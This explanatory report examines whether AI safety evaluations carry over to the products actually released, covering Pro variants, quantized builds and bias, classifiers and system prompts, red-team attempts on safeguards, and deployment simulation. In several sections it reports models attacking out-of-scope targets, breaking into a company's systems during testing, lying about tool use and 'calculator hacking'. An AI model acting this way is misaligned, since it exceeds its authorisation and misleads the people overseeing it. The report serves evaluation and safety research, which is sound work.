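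The argument for reusing the tests is that Pro has no knowledge or skills that the underlying weights lack. Anyone with access to the ordinary model can already ask it the same question many times and have it choose the best answer. If the developer has shown that the ordinary model is safe even when a malicious user builds software around it, that result should also cover Pro, which is a fairly mild example of such software. Rerunning every test would also be expensive, because each Pro answer costs a lot.

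That argument depends on testers having drawn as much capability from the ordinary model as Pro does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), like the card for o3-mini, calls its capability results a lower bound, and a Pro version could plausibly exceed them.

UK AISI's results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggest how much extra attempts can raise a score. On expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 52.4% of single attempts but solved 71.4% of the tasks when it had five tries at each. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts, so five tries with the old model did about as well as one with the new model, though the margins of error are 16 to 20 points. A Pro version that made five attempts would probably gain less, because it would have to pick its best attempt, whereas the five-try score counts a task as solved if any attempt works. UK AISI also found that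 scores kept rising with the length of each attempt, up to the limit it had set of 50 million tokens (small pieces of text).

Extra attempts could also change how often a model refuses. If the ordinary model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time and Pro makes eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt complies is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. The real figure would be lower because attempts at the same request tend to resemble one another. Pro's refusal rate also depends on how it selects the final answer, so it can't be inferred from the refusal rate of a single attempt. Pro could be less safe than the ordinary model if the selection step favours the most complete answer, or safer if it favours caution.

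On balance, it is reasonable to reuse a model's behaviour results as a first estimate for a variant, but capability tests need a separate run whenever the ordinary model is close to a threshold. OpenAI largely did this for GPT-5.5. It says in the system card's introduction that it generally treats GPT-5.5's results as proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately where the extra computation could materially affect the risk.

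Where OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro separately, some results differed noticeably. On a multiple-choice test of the practical, unwritten knowledge involved in making biological weapons, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80%, while Pro scored slightly above it, at 81.67%. On a set of biochemistry problems, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, which was 1.35 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, while Pro scored 39.26%, which was 8.29 points higher. Neither result changed OpenAI's decision, because it already treated GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and had set a 30% jump as the threshold for investigating biochemistry further. The same differences could have affected the decision for a model just below the "High" level.

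Mahajan and his co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, partly because OpenAI's classifiers also cover its hosted models. Their more lasting complaint is about disclosure. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had made a similar point about o3-pro, arguing that a company should say so if it decides a variant is too similar to be worth testing again. OpenAI does this in the GPT-5.5 card. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra was due to follow for paying users, but the safety overview at the front of OpenAI's Astra card does not mention it.

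### Llama 4 Maverick

With Pro, the tested and released products probably shared weights, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a confirmed case where they did not. When Meta released Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a second-place score on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta noted that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

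LMArena responded that Meta should have said more clearly that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the public version to the ranking, where it came 32nd. The case shows how differently two models with the same name can perform on the same test after different post-training. It was not a failure of safety testing, because LMArena measures which answers people like.

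### What rounding does to a model

Quantized builds are harder to notice, because a company can compress a model without changing anything that a user sees, and some hosts do not disclose the precision they use. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run. A weight stored in 16 bits can take 65,536 values, but one stored in 3 bits can take only eight, for example −1, −0.75, −0.5 and so on up to 0.75. The developer therefore moves each weight to one of the available values.

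Suppose a tiny model has three weights: 0.60, −0.40 and −0.15. On the 3-bit scale, the nearest values are 0.50, −0.50 and −0.25. The model multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results. It declines a request if the total is positive and complies if the total is negative.

| Request | Inputs | Total before rounding | Total after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 4, 1, 1 | 2.40 − 0.40 − 0.15 = 1.85 | 2.00 − 0.50 − 0.25 = 1.25 |
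| Mildly loaded question | 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 − 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.05 | 0.50 − 0.50 − 0.25 = −0.25 |

The model still refuses the harmful request because the total was far above zero before rounding. The second total was only just positive, and rounding pushes it below zero. All three errors here go in the same direction, while in a real model, with billions of weights, many of the errors cancel out. Compression is still most likely to change the decisions that were already close.

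### Stereotypes that short tests miss

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) uses this idea to explain why a compressed model might pass its safety tests and still behave worse. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, so those decisions should have wide margins. They train models much less to avoid bringing up stereotypes in long answers, so the margins there may be narrow. Many compression methods also choose which weights to store with extra precision by running the model on sample text. That text is typically code and chat, which contains little that would identify the weights that matter for bias.

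Ferrara's main experiment used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), at several levels of compression. He gave it standard tests of refusal, standard multiple-choice tests of bias, and open-ended requests in eight languages, including Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. One request was for advice on handling tenants who are behind on rent, some of them students and some middle-aged. The model could answer without generalising about either group, but it could also make a generalisation. Other AI models judged whether each answer endorsed a stereotype.

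| Measure | 16 bits per weight | 5.24 bits | 2.79 bits | 1.13 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Avoids bias in multiple-choice questions | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 94.7% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 87.7% |
| Stereotypes in open answers, judged by Claude Sonnet 5 | Not run | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Stereotypes in open answers, judged by Qwen3-8B | Not run | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

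The scores in the first two rows barely change, even at about one bit per weight, but Claude Sonnet 5, which judged the open-ended answers, found a stereotype in about a quarter of them. Someone who ran only the first two tests would conclude that compression had no effect on safety. The pattern was similar for Google's Gemma-4-31B, where the same judge found stereotypes in 27.6% of answers at 4.9 bits and 31.7% at 2.2 bits.

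The one-quarter figure depends heavily on which model judges the answers. Qwen3-8B, which belongs to the same model family as the main test subject, flagged far fewer stereotypes than Claude. The rate of stereotyped answers nearly doubles as compression increases when Qwen3-8B is the judge, but stays roughly flat when Claude is. Ferrara therefore treats the increase as provisional and bases his main claim on the contrast between the short tests and the open answers. He also had another model grade 48 answers that Qwen3-8B had marked as stereotyped, and 10 contained no biased content by that model's grading, so Qwen3-8B also raises some false alarms.

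Ferrara did not run the open-ended test on the uncompressed Qwen model, so the results can't show whether compression caused the stereotypes. The uncompressed model may also produce them in a quarter of its answers, in which case compression has little to do with it. His statement that a compressed model reaches users "measurably more biased" therefore goes further than these results allow. They do show that a model can score very well on refusal and multiple-choice tests while its open-ended answers remain a problem, which matters for full-precision models as well.

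A second set of open-ended prompts, CEB, provides better evidence that compression itself does harm. Between 5.24 and 2.79 bits, the share of biased answers rose from 13.5% to 23.0% when scored by the independent judge, and from 3.5% to 21.9% when scored by Qwen3-8B. Each level had about 960 answers, but Ferrara still describes this part of the study as underpowered. He also screened five smaller models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini, and found no clear change in any of them between mild and heavy compression.

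Other research points to a small effect that varies with the test. According to Ferrara's summary, *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi et al., 2025) used 13 benchmarks and found that aggressive compression slightly increased stereotyping in generated text, reduced toxicity, and left sentiment unchanged. Ferrara also cites a 2025 study of 66 quantized variants, in which Kharinaev and colleagues found that alignment got worse. Compression therefore does not always preserve a model's safety training as well as it preserved Qwen's.

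The multiple-choice results conflict too. Rath and Maliakkal (2026) found that compression to three bits turned between 6% and 21% of previously unbiased answers into stereotyped ones, on the same benchmark where Ferrara's scores hardly moved. Part of the reason may be that answers flip in both directions and cancel out in the average, as Hua and colleagues (2026) suggest, but this can't explain the whole difference. The uncompressed Qwen model gave biased or otherwise wrong answers to only 2.8% of the questions. If 6% of its correct answers had become wrong, its score would have dropped by at least 3 points even if every wrong answer had become correct, but it dropped by only 0.4. Differences between the models or compression methods probably account for the rest, so a developer can't rely on somebody else's reassuring result for a different build.

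Reasoning before answering does not always make up for compression. It roughly halved Qwen's rate of stereotypes, as judged by Qwen3-8B, but made almost no difference for Gemma. At 4.9 bits, the judge flagged 18 of 480 Gemma answers with reasoning and 18 of 480 without it.

The practical step for a developer that compresses a model it has already tested is to repeat the open-ended tests on the compressed build, in more than one language, alongside the quicker refusal tests. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) also recommends that evaluation reports state the precision of the tested model. A build's label doesn't reliably give this, because compression methods often keep sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. A "2-bit" build of Qwen, for example, averaged 2.79 bits per weight. In the underlying study, builds had 11% to 40% more bits than their labels suggested.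 The article instead says they were more compressed than labeled, by a factor of three to 14, but that figure apparently describes how much smaller the compressed models are than the originals.

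## Safeguards, system prompts and tools: what was switched on during the test

Safeguards can greatly change a model's test results. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Their joint system card, released in June 2026, reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on hacking tests (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detected the subject and passed the work to Opus 4.8.

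The first premise therefore held completely. The results still differed because of what Anthropic had put around the weights, which the second premise covers.

### What each layer does

When a programmer asks a coding agent to look for security flaws in a program, the system prompt may specify when the agent should ask for permission, while classifiers determine which parts of the work to block. According to Anthropic, the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 let the model search source code for flaws but block it from searching compiled programs (the form a computer runs), because attackers are more likely to need to search those.

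Tools determine what the model can do with its answer. If it can run code, for instance, it can check whether a suspected flaw is real instead of only suggesting where one might be. The scaffold lets the model try again after a failure, and may also restrict it. In OpenAI's Codex, for example, a second model reviews certain commands and blocks those it judges unsafe. Monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour while the agent works or afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools.

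A test of the weights alone can overestimate or underestimate the risk of the released product. Classifiers and monitoring tend to make a product safer than its weights, but tools and a good scaffold make it more capable and therefore possibly more dangerous.

The combined effect of several safeguards is also difficult to work out from separate tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which leaves 8.5%. If a hypothetical classifier caught 90% of harmful requests, and its mistakes were independent of the model's, 0.85% (0.085 × 0.10) would get past both. But a request disguised well enough to fool the model may fool the classifier too. If the classifier caught only half of the requests that the model let through, 4.25% would get past both, five times as many.

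A model's safeguards can differ between products, and between accounts on the same product. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it considers higher risk. When Astra's monitor interrupts a task, ChatGPT and Codex may ask the user to review the action, while in the API the task stops. When a request to Fable 5 is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. In the API, the developer gets a refusal unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

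### Three test configurations

Testers mostly choose between three arrangements, each of which supports a different kind of claim.

| What testers run | What the result can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | How much the model could contribute to harm if its safeguards failed | How often users would get harmful help |
| Safeguarded weights without the product layer | How the model behaves by itself | What classifiers, monitoring, prompts and tools change |
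| Full product | What a particular group of users gets | Which layer did the work, and what happens without it |

A developer that tests a model for dangerous skills with its refusals in place has to correct for them. OpenAI did this for Astra on the 60-question test of practical knowledge about biological weapons that it had also given to GPT-5.5 Pro. Astra scored 63.33%, which rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as a success. OpenAI's warning level is the experts' score of 80%, so Astra's score without refusals could be on either side of it. OpenAI cautiously used the higher figure, but testing a helpful-only version, without the refusals, would have narrowed the range.

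When developers test a model's behaviour, they often use the safeguarded weights without the product layer. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests to Astra this way, to check that the model's "underlying behavior meets our safety bar". This is useful because the model's own refusals still work if a classifier fails. But the results may not match what ChatGPT users see. For example, OpenAI's deception tests left out the standard instructions against deception that its products include.

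Anthropic's main tests of how Opus 5 handles harmful requests also left out the real-time probes and later monitoring that the company uses in production. Anthropic ran one bias test in a setup even less like the consumer product, with no system prompt and with "thinking" (reasoning before the answer) switched off. Claude.ai offers Opus 5 only with thinking on.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5's cyber safeguards come closer to testing the full product. An automated attacker, a helpful-only model, could make up to 400 calls to the protected model and learned when the safeguards blocked it. Three outside firms also tried to get past the safeguards. Trajectory Labs completed one of the harmful tasks in about 100 hours, while 10a Labs and Gray Swan completed none. These tests used an earlier snapshot of the model, but Anthropic considers them representative because its safeguards generally work the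 same way across snapshots. That reasoning is more plausible for separate classifiers than for refusals trained into the model itself.

Developers sometimes apply a test result from one configuration to another without repeating the test. Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. This is reasonable for requests that Fable 5's own weights answer, but Opus 4.8 takes over some requests. The inference probably holds for those too, because Anthropic had found similar levels of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. It would be weaker if the replacement model showed more misaligned behaviour.

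### Results before and after mitigations

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue that developers should publish results from tests run both before and after safeguards are added. The first set shows how dangerous the model could be if the safeguards failed, and the second shows whether they work. A model that looks safe may simply lack dangerous capabilities, in which case its safeguards might not be good enough for a more capable successor. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may still have dangerous knowledge, which someone who stole its weights could extract.

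To illustrate this, they tested four models from 2024. To measure knowledge, they asked chemistry questions that were related to weapons but harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make, and recorded how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
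|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 have similar knowledge scores, and o1 and Gemini have similar compliance rates, so comparing the models' risk requires both measures. If a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the harmless questions, multiplying its accuracy by its compliance rate gives a rough estimate of the share of dangerous requests that get correct, harmful help. That share is at least 35% for GPT-4o (0.70 × 0.50) and at most about 11% for o1 (0.75 × 0.15). If the safeguards failed completely, both would rise to 70–75%.

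Bowen and colleagues did not have access to versions of the models without mitigations, so they substituted another knowledge test for the one they recommend. They chose the thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance only as illustrations. The exercise shows how to read the two results together but does not establish that any of the four models was safe.

Bowen and colleagues found that reporting was uneven in early 2025. OpenAI had published results from both before and after mitigations for o1. Anthropic had reported capabilities from "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but no results after mitigations, while Google had published only results after mitigations for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had published no safety tests for R1. Practice has since improved at some companies. Anthropic's influence-campaign test of Opus 5, for instance, used both a helpful-only and a safeguarded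 version. Bowen and colleagues also wanted government institutes to test models before mitigations are applied, and CAISI now often receives such versions.

### Fine-tuning a model for the test

Even a helpful-only version may not be the most capable version possible, because fine-tuning it on a specialised subject, such as designing a pathogen, could make it more skilled at that subject. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that developers should test versions fine-tuned in this way. According to that piece, OpenAI is the only company that has committed to doing so, and there is limited public evidence that it does.

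The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, weaker models, which supports that doubt. For Astra, OpenAI lists prompting and scaffolding among the methods it used to bring out the model's abilities, and warns that fine-tuning could bring out more. OpenAI may have fine-tuned Astra for some tests, but it doesn't list fine-tuning among those methods.

One reader of the post, whose team had started work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled warning that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. That is too strong, because a high score is a useful warning even without fine-tuning, though a low score does not establish the limit of what the model can do.

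A developer could object that fine-tuning requires specialised data, experts and time for every new model, and produces a more dangerous copy that the developer then has to guard. The developer could also argue that the result has little relevance, because ordinary customers of a hosted model can't freely retrain its weights.

The objection about relevance does not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. It is stronger for hosted models, but it assumes that the weights stay secure. Anthropic thinks that a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights, but doesn't believe that such states are currently prioritising this. According to the post, companies also sometimes have specialised versions for internal use and don't seem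 to test those either.

Cost is a good reason not to fine-tune every model for every risk. Fine-tuning is most justified when the weights will be public, or when the model's ordinary score is close enough to a danger threshold that extra training could push it over. Even then, the test wouldn't establish a permanent maximum for the model's capabilities because, as another reader of the post pointed out, people keep building better scaffolds for a model after its release.

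### Which Astra did the tests describe?

OpenAI tested Astra in several configurations and labels some of the results accordingly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. A note beside the exploit results says they reflect Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration". Daybreak Blue gives defenders access to more of the model's cybersecurity abilities, and OpenAI planned to open the programme after an initial group of testers.

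This configuration suits a capability test, but the score doesn't measure what ordinary users can do. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports the 100% score right after saying that the released model is limited to defensive tasks and that exploit creation is blocked for now. Both statements are correct, but they apply to different configurations.

In a test of whether models stay within their task, OpenAI left its safeguards in "observation-only mode", so they could record what the model did but not stop it. The test used the hardest tasks from an earlier hacking evaluation, during which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI added a nearby target that the model was not supposed to attack. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of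 runs, while Astra never did.

Letting the attacks continue was the right choice for measuring the model's own tendencies, because a safeguard that stopped Sol early would have hidden them. The 55.4% rate therefore does not apply to the public product. OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the original break-in. If so, the agents were more dangerous during testing than they would have been in the released product, and the test environment needed its own protections.

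UK AISI also tested Astra before release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated all the tools and websites, so Astra could not reach any real system. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%), according to OpenAI.

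The results show that Astra's weights can produce serious unauthorised behaviour in this setting, and that the wording of the instructions has a large effect. The test didn't include the public version's classifiers or the monitor that can stop a task, so the results don't show how often the public version would behave this way or whether those protections would work. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions.

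### The claude.ai website and the bare API

Anthropic compared Opus 5 with and without the claude.ai system prompt, which gives one of the clearer measurements of how configuration affects a model's behavior. For single requests, it measured how often the model avoided helping with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. For longer conversations, another model played a user who had a harmful aim or was in distress, and Anthropic measured how often Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout.

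| Measure | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: response did not help | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Harmless requests: refused | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Long conversations on suicide and self-harm: appropriate | 69% | 90% |
| Long conversations on child safety: appropriate | 86% | 99% |
| Long conversations on elections: appropriate | 91% | 91% |

On claude.ai, the model helped with 1.46% of harmful requests, down from 3.66%. It refused harmless requests about five times as often, though still less than 1 in 200 times. The largest improvement was in conversations about self-harm, where both figures have a margin of error of 9 points. Results on elections didn't change, so a system prompt that improves safety on one subject may not do so on another.

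Part of the improvement came from addressing problems that Anthropic had found in testing. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 sometimes gave long, overly detailed answers to people at risk and speculated about their diagnosis. Before release, Anthropic added instructions to the claude.ai system prompt to discourage this, and its reviewers found that the new prompt meaningfully reduced the problem. A mental-health app that another company builds through the API does not automatically get these instructions. Anthropic encourages those developers to add comparable safeguards.

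The system prompt may not account for the whole difference, because the claude.ai results come only from runs with thinking on, while the API results combine runs with thinking on and off. To isolate the effect of the prompt, Anthropic would have to compare claude.ai and API results with the same thinking setting.

The configuration can also change which model looks safer. In the conversations about self-harm, Opus 5 scored 69% and Fable 5 scored 58% without a system prompt, but on claude.ai Fable 5 led by 96% to 90%. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons, so neither order is certain. Still, the claude.ai scores would give little guidance to a developer choosing between the models for an app with no system prompt.

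### The same instructions, different models

OpenAI tested Sol and Astra with and without its confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells an agent when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The tests used simulated workplace software and tasks designed to make mistakes likely. The policy reduced Sol's rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and Astra's from 3.4% to 3.0%.

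Astra had less room to improve, probably because OpenAI had trained it to be careful with consequential actions. Sol's rate was about 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. Users get the policy by default, so the second comparison is more relevant to them. The policy didn't reduce every kind of mistake, as Astra's rate of leaking data was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues looked for this kind of variation across companies in a stress test. They wrote four system prompts, which they call scaffolds. One set up a plain chatbot, and the other three told the model to ask clarifying questions first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user verify the answer. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each prompt, producing 180 transcripts. Two coders who didn't know which prompt was in use scored the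 answers from 0 to 2. The table gives the average scores for verification support, meaning how well an answer helped the user check it, on the 12 questions that left out important details.

| Model | Plain chatbot | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Help the user verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

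With the verification prompt, Opus 4.7 reached the maximum score on all 12 questions, but GPT-4o's average did not change. Llama 4 Scout got its highest score as a plain chatbot, though the differences between its scores were not statistically significant. If this pattern is general, a company that switches its product to another model has to test its system prompt again, because instructions that worked for the old model may have no effect on the new one.

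The study is too small to establish how general the pattern is. It had 12 questions per cell, and the scaffolds were only system prompts, with no tools or memory. The GPT-4o result also needs repeating. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a separate illustrative example in which GPT-4o responds to the verification prompt as intended, with a confidence level, its assumptions and ways to check the answer.

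They propose that anyone who reports a result also state the scaffold, the context of use and the configurations that the evidence covers, and write "not measured" where necessary. Anyone reporting Opus 5's 98.54% would then state that the test used single requests in seven languages, with thinking switched on and a near-final claude.ai system prompt, and would write "not measured" for the effect of the production probes and monitoring.

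## Whether test inputs resemble real use

Opus 5's 98.54% is also an average over the requests that Anthropic chose. A different mix of requests would give a different score, even with the same weights and configuration. The third premise is that test inputs resemble those in real use closely enough for the score to apply there too.

It is hard to make test inputs resemble real use for a general-purpose product. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that teachers planning lessons use the same models very differently from software developers. An overall average may describe neither group.

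### The failure rate as a weighted average

The overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates for each kind of conversation, weighted by that kind's share of use, wᵢ. This is the same calculation as for a product with a router.

Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of short conversations and 5% of long ones. Its developer tests it mostly on short conversations, but the product attracts people who have long conversations with it.

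| | Short conversations | Long conversations | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 95% | 5% | 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345% |
| Product | 40% | 60% | 0.40 × 0.1% + 0.60 × 5% = 3.04% |

The product fails nearly nine times as often as it did in the test, although the test measured both rates correctly. A larger test with the same mix of inputs would still give a rate of about 0.345%, only with more precision.

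If the developer publishes a separate failure rate for each kind of conversation, a company that knows how often its users have each kind can put those shares into the formula and get 3.04% without running a new test. The developer's test must include enough conversations of each kind. A test of 1,000 conversations with this mix would include only 50 long ones, and there would be about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) that none of them failed.

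Testers can't recalculate the failure rate for a kind of input that the test left out. If they never sampled a share q of real use, the failure rate on that share could be anything from 0 to 1. With a failure rate of s on the rest, the overall rate lies between (1 − q)s and (1 − q)s + q. For s = 0.345% and q = 10%, this range is about 0.3% to 10.3%. People usually narrow it by assuming that the missing inputs resemble the sampled ones. For example, a model that rarely fails in English probably won't fail every time in Portuguese, but an English test can't confirm this.

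### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

A test can also miss a failure because it is rare. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, one conversation avoids it with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Testers would need to sample about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance. A product that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce the failure about ten times a day.

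To find rare failures, testers usually choose inputs that are more likely to cause them, but the share of bad answers in the test then no longer indicates how often they occur in real use. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 15.9% of the prompts about hate, but in ordinary ChatGPT traffic the rate was 0.038% of replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures and proposes a way to estimate the second before release.

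### Deployment Simulation

The method replays past conversations with the new model. OpenAI announced it in June 2026, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It has five steps:

1. Researchers randomly sample messages that users sent to the previous model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. They remove the old model's reply and everything after it, and the new model writes a reply instead.
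3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Another model grades the replies for each known misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast.
5. After release, researchers apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

In the weighted average, the shares wᵢ come from recent use, so testers don't have to guess them. Williams and colleagues tried the method on the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They tracked 20 behaviours, including harassment, help with violent crime, invented facts and lying about tool use.

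For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They say the first set, dated 6 March 2026, preceded the release, but OpenAI launched the model on 5 March. This matters little because the period they measured began on 12 March. It matters more that they improved the simulation after release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before they first inspected the results. They therefore made the main forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but too late for OpenAI to use them in deciding whether to release the model. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

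### How accurate the forecasts were

In 13 cases, a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted an increase or decrease in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). The gap is large but based on few cases. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism. None of the models had given an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the test could not register any change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

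These comparisons cover only nine kinds of disallowed content, because the Challenging Prompts don't test the other behaviours. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* gives the 92% figure right after mentioning all 20 categories, so readers could think it applies to all of them. Across all 20, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the larger changes 84% of the time.

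The method also forecasts how often each behaviour will occur. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. It also includes the rate for GPT-5.2 as a simple alternative forecast.

| Behaviour | Simulation's forecast | Rate for the previous model | Actual rate |
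|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted very closely how often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools, while assuming that it would lie as rarely as GPT-5.2 would have been badly wrong. But across all 20 behaviours, the simulation's average score was slightly worse than that of assuming no change, on the statistical measure chosen in advance, even though the simulation was closer on 11 of them. One reason is that many rates barely moved between the two models. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer on eight.

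The evidence that the simulation forecasts rates better than the Challenging Prompts is also modest. The final comparison favoured the simulation (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't count this as a confirmed result because they had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The correction improved those forecasts.

An audit of simulated replies can discover a new kind of failure and still greatly misjudge how common it will be. In "calculator hacking", GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI was not tracking this behaviour when it released the model, and the audit would have found it beforehand. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's forecast of how often the behaviour would occur was too low by a factor of 21.

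To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This kept the users and the model the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. The largest errors therefore seem to have come more from the configuration, which the second premise covers, than from a change in what users asked.

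### What a replay leaves out

That result applies to successive models that people used in similar ways. Past traffic is a poorer guide when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, because people haven't yet asked for it. News events, seasons and new tools also change what people ask. In the GPT-5 data, a behaviour's frequency often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available.

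The sample also excluded Temporary Chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex and any conversation with a file attached. All of these belong to the unsampled share q. A low rate of invented facts in the sampled conversations is weak evidence of how often the model invents facts when someone uploads a contract and asks for a summary.

Each replay produces only one new reply. The earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model, and the user might have responded differently to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Testing only one reply could still matter for failures that develop gradually, because a bad answer may depend on how the same model answered earlier.

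Rare behaviours are the hardest to measure. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Even when a behaviour occurs at exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has only about a 63% chance of including an example. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling in the calculation. OpenAI presents its method as an addition to red teaming and other adversarial tests, which remain necessary for rare but severe failures.

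### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat requires only text, but replaying a coding agent's session may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model make those calls on live systems could cause the damage the researchers were trying to forecast, so they used a second model to simulate the tools' responses.

The second model had the original run to copy from, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. The researchers used about 120,000 runs of GPT-5.4 by OpenAI's own employees and had GPT-5.5 continue them. A judge model then saw the real ending of a run next to a simulated one and guessed which was real. Without the extra information, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the error rate was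 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

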